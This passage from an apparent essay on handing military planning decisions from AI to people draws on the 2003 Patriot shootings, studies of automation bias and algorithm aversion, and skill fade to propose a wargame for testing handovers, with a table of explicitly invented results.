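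Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested ways to divide work between people and AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. This works while the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. After a rule change, an AI planner may be most confident where it is most wrong, and the policy would automate those decisions. A rule for handing decisions to people therefore needs an outside check, such as an alarm that compares forecasts with results, that can force a handover even when the planner is confident.

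### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Giving people the final decision doesn't ensure that they will correct the software's errors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews operating the Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified as missiles.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified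 the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The British board of inquiry found eight groups of contributing factors. The Tornado's descent met the Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad and based on missiles from around the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they knew little about other aircraft in the area. The Tornado's identification system had also failed without its crew knowing.

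The American account was narrower. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's identification system. It found no negligence because the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Both accounts can be true, but the British one is more useful for designing a handover because it explains why the people in charge had so little chance of catching the error.

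On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile and told its command centre. The command centre, and then a second battery, made the same mistake. According to Central Command's summary, quoted in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), these reports made the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The three groups' agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because they were using the same kind of system and sharing their conclusions.

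The system also did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and that none caused damage. But Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, was suited to heavy missile attacks, and those nine missiles came amid 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

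Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. But there were so few real missiles that those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of Patriot's 11 engagements. If Patriot had engaged 900 missiles, the mistakes would have been about one engagement in 450. The crews' level of trust might have been reasonable in a war with that many missiles, but it was far too high in the one they were fighting.

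In an Army Research Laboratory study, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) traces the problem through Patriot's development. Operational tests had already shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. As engineers automated more of the system, the crew's job changed from operating it to supervising it, but training still consisted mainly of fixed drills. A planning staff could become similarly unprepared if its members approve AI plans every day and never practise rejecting one.

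### Do officers trust AI advice too much or too little?

Automation bias led the Patriot crews to trust a machine too readily, but people also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's sound advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and judged whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, usually received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

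In a survey, people who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge had a better balance between aversion and over-reliance. A short introductory course on a planning aid could therefore leave officers more vulnerable to its mistakes than no course, though the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not follow anyone through training.

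Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. A separate analysis, limited to trials with wrong advice and adjusted for skill at the task, put the rates at 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The adjustment matters because the cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice questions right and the public 52 per cent.

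Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4 per cent of trials against 45.1 per cent), but the true rate of aversion may be much lower. Each cadet did five easy trials and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, which comes to roughly 520 trials for the whole group. The published percentages are based on 516 trials, so they seem to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

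Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was thoroughly tested (8.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent). Giving weight to testing is sensible while conditions stay the same. After a rule change, the label "thoroughly tested" refers to the old rules and may mislead officers who rely on it. A planning aid should therefore show which rules its testers used.

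The experiment probably understates automation bias in planning, because participants had to give their own answer before seeing the advice. A busy staff is more likely to start from the AI's plan. Horowitz also said the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", according to Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026).

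Other military studies have found people ignoring or distrusting AI. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers 12 short video clips each and asked them to decide whether to shoot the person who appeared (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some clips had labels that imitated AI software, identifying objects correctly or incorrectly. Neither kind of label had a statistically significant effect on whether participants made the right decision. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, and the participants could see the person for themselves. The sample was also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

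*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real military targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. It found strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Adding explanations to the AI's advice reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. An explanation can help after a rule change if it exposes the outdated assumption. For example, instead of "north is safer," the advice could read "north, because one convoy in ten is lost there," so that an officer can check the loss rate.

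Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as trusting it. When the cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. The Australian trainees had their own view of the scene, whereas the Patriot crews had a symbol on a screen and about a minute to act on it. A convoy staff is more like the Patriot crews, because it cannot see the road and depends on reports that the AI may have summarised. Automation bias is therefore the greater danger until the staff notices the drone. After that, aversion may be the greater danger, since officers who have just lost convoys by following the planner's advice may also reject its corrected plan. If they keep splitting the convoys evenly when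 the updated planner recommends the south, they will lose 40 in 100 instead of 30.

### Takeover time and fading skill

A person who takes over also needs situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and being able to predict what will happen next. An officer who has approved AI plans for several hours may know which road each convoy is using but not why the planner rejected the other road.

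Aviation shows how badly things can go when people suddenly have to take over from automation. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could still have flown the aircraft safely, but one of them raised the nose until it stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

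Planning usually allows more time than that, but people need more time to plan. In DASH 3, an Air Force experiment, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce a plan, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. If those figures applied to Blue's staff and each attempt was independent, one team would need five plans, taking about 95 minutes, to have at least a 95 per cent chance of a viable one. If a convoy left every half hour, three would depart in that time. Blue can use a prepared plan, even a poor one, until the staff have a better one. When people must decide within a minute, as the Patriot crew did, a prepared response may be the only practical one.

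Skills may also fade when people stop using them. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in about 28 per cent of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop, and spotting growths is not much like planning. Still, the drop came within months, so a headquarters that uses a planner every day should not assume that its officers can still do the work themselves. Dobos and colleagues describe a similar worry about ethical judgement, known as moral deskilling, but their experiment did not test it.

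Even skilled people may be slow to abandon an old rule. In experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942, people practised one method for measuring out water with jars of different sizes. Many then kept using it when a much easier method was available, and some failed at a problem that the practised method could not solve. Language models make a similar mistake when they give the familiar answer to an altered puzzle.

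Whole organisations do this too. Hawley describes how Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War strengthened the view that crews should trust the system without question. Users kept believing that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, although tests had shown that it could. People have an advantage when the response requires an action missing from the software, such as sending a courier. But there is little reason to assume that they will adapt faster than a good AI when the task is to notice that a familiar road has become dangerous.

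### How to test a handover in a wargame

After the Patriot shootings, the Defense Science Board recommended training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A wargame can use similar scenarios to test whether a planning staff is ready to take over from an AI.

A planning cell, a small team of staff officers, works with the AI for several hours on ordinary convoys. The AI's advice is good during this period, so the officers have reason to trust it. At a random time, the umpires raise the northern loss rate to 0.50 without telling the cell. The cell can take over planning from the AI at any time.

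The testers measure how long the cell takes to notice the change, how long it then takes to produce a workable plan, and how good that plan is. They should define each measure before the game starts. The moment of noticing could be when someone first says or writes that the northern road has become more dangerous. A plan is workable if umpires who know the new loss rate judge that the convoys could carry it out. The umpires should not know which cell wrote the plan. The testers can score the plan's quality by running it through the simulator many times and counting the losses.

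Two kinds of comparison cell play the same scenario, one with no AI and one that follows the AI's advice throughout. The table gives invented results for games with 40 convoys before the change and 40 after it. The cell without AI splits its convoys evenly until it has a new plan. The handover cell sends its convoys north until it notices the change, then splits them while it works on a plan. Every cell eventually sends all its convoys south.

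| Cell | Convoys until it notices | Convoys until it moves south | Expected losses before the change | Expected losses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 | 8 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| AI, then handover | 12 | 18 | 4.0 | 15.0 |
| AI throughout | Not measured | 20 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

The handover cell, which had relied on the AI before taking over, needed ten more convoys than the cell without AI to reach a good plan. Even so, it lost one fewer convoy than it would have with the AI still in charge. Over the whole game, the handover cell lost the fewest convoys, 19.0 against 20.8 for the cell without AI. If the rules had changed after only ten convoys, the cell without AI would have done best, with 14.8 losses against 16.0. Testers should therefore report losses before and after the change separately, because the total depends on how long the old rules lasted.

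Some handover cells should receive an alarm when the rules change, so that testers can tell whether officers have trouble noticing the change or trouble planning after it. Announcing the change serves the same purpose in tests of the software. Officers who struggle even with the alarm may need more practice planning without the AI. Other cells should play with no rule change, so that testers can count unnecessary handovers and measure the harm they do.

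Observers have to measure the officers' awareness without giving away the surprise. They can pause every game at the same times and ask several questions, such as where the convoys are, how much fuel the southern depot has and how likely the next northern convoy is to arrive. If they asked only about the northern road, the officers would know where to look.

These games need many participants. Suppose the testers want to detect a difference of six convoys in the average time to notice a hidden change, and the standard deviation among cells of the same kind is about eight convoys. For 80 per cent power with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false positive, they need about 28 cells of each kind. With five officers per cell, comparing two kinds takes 280 officers. Detecting a difference of 12 convoys would take only about seven cells of each kind. Using the same officers again would reduce the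 number needed, but officers who have already met one hidden change will be looking for the next.

A one-day game can show how several hours of reliance on the AI affect awareness, but not how months of it affect skill. To measure the long-term effect, a headquarters could have its officers plan without the AI before introducing it, then repeat the exercise every six months with a new scenario of similar difficulty. Officers at a headquarters that has not yet adopted the AI could do the same exercises, so that testers can distinguish fading skill from differences between the scenarios.
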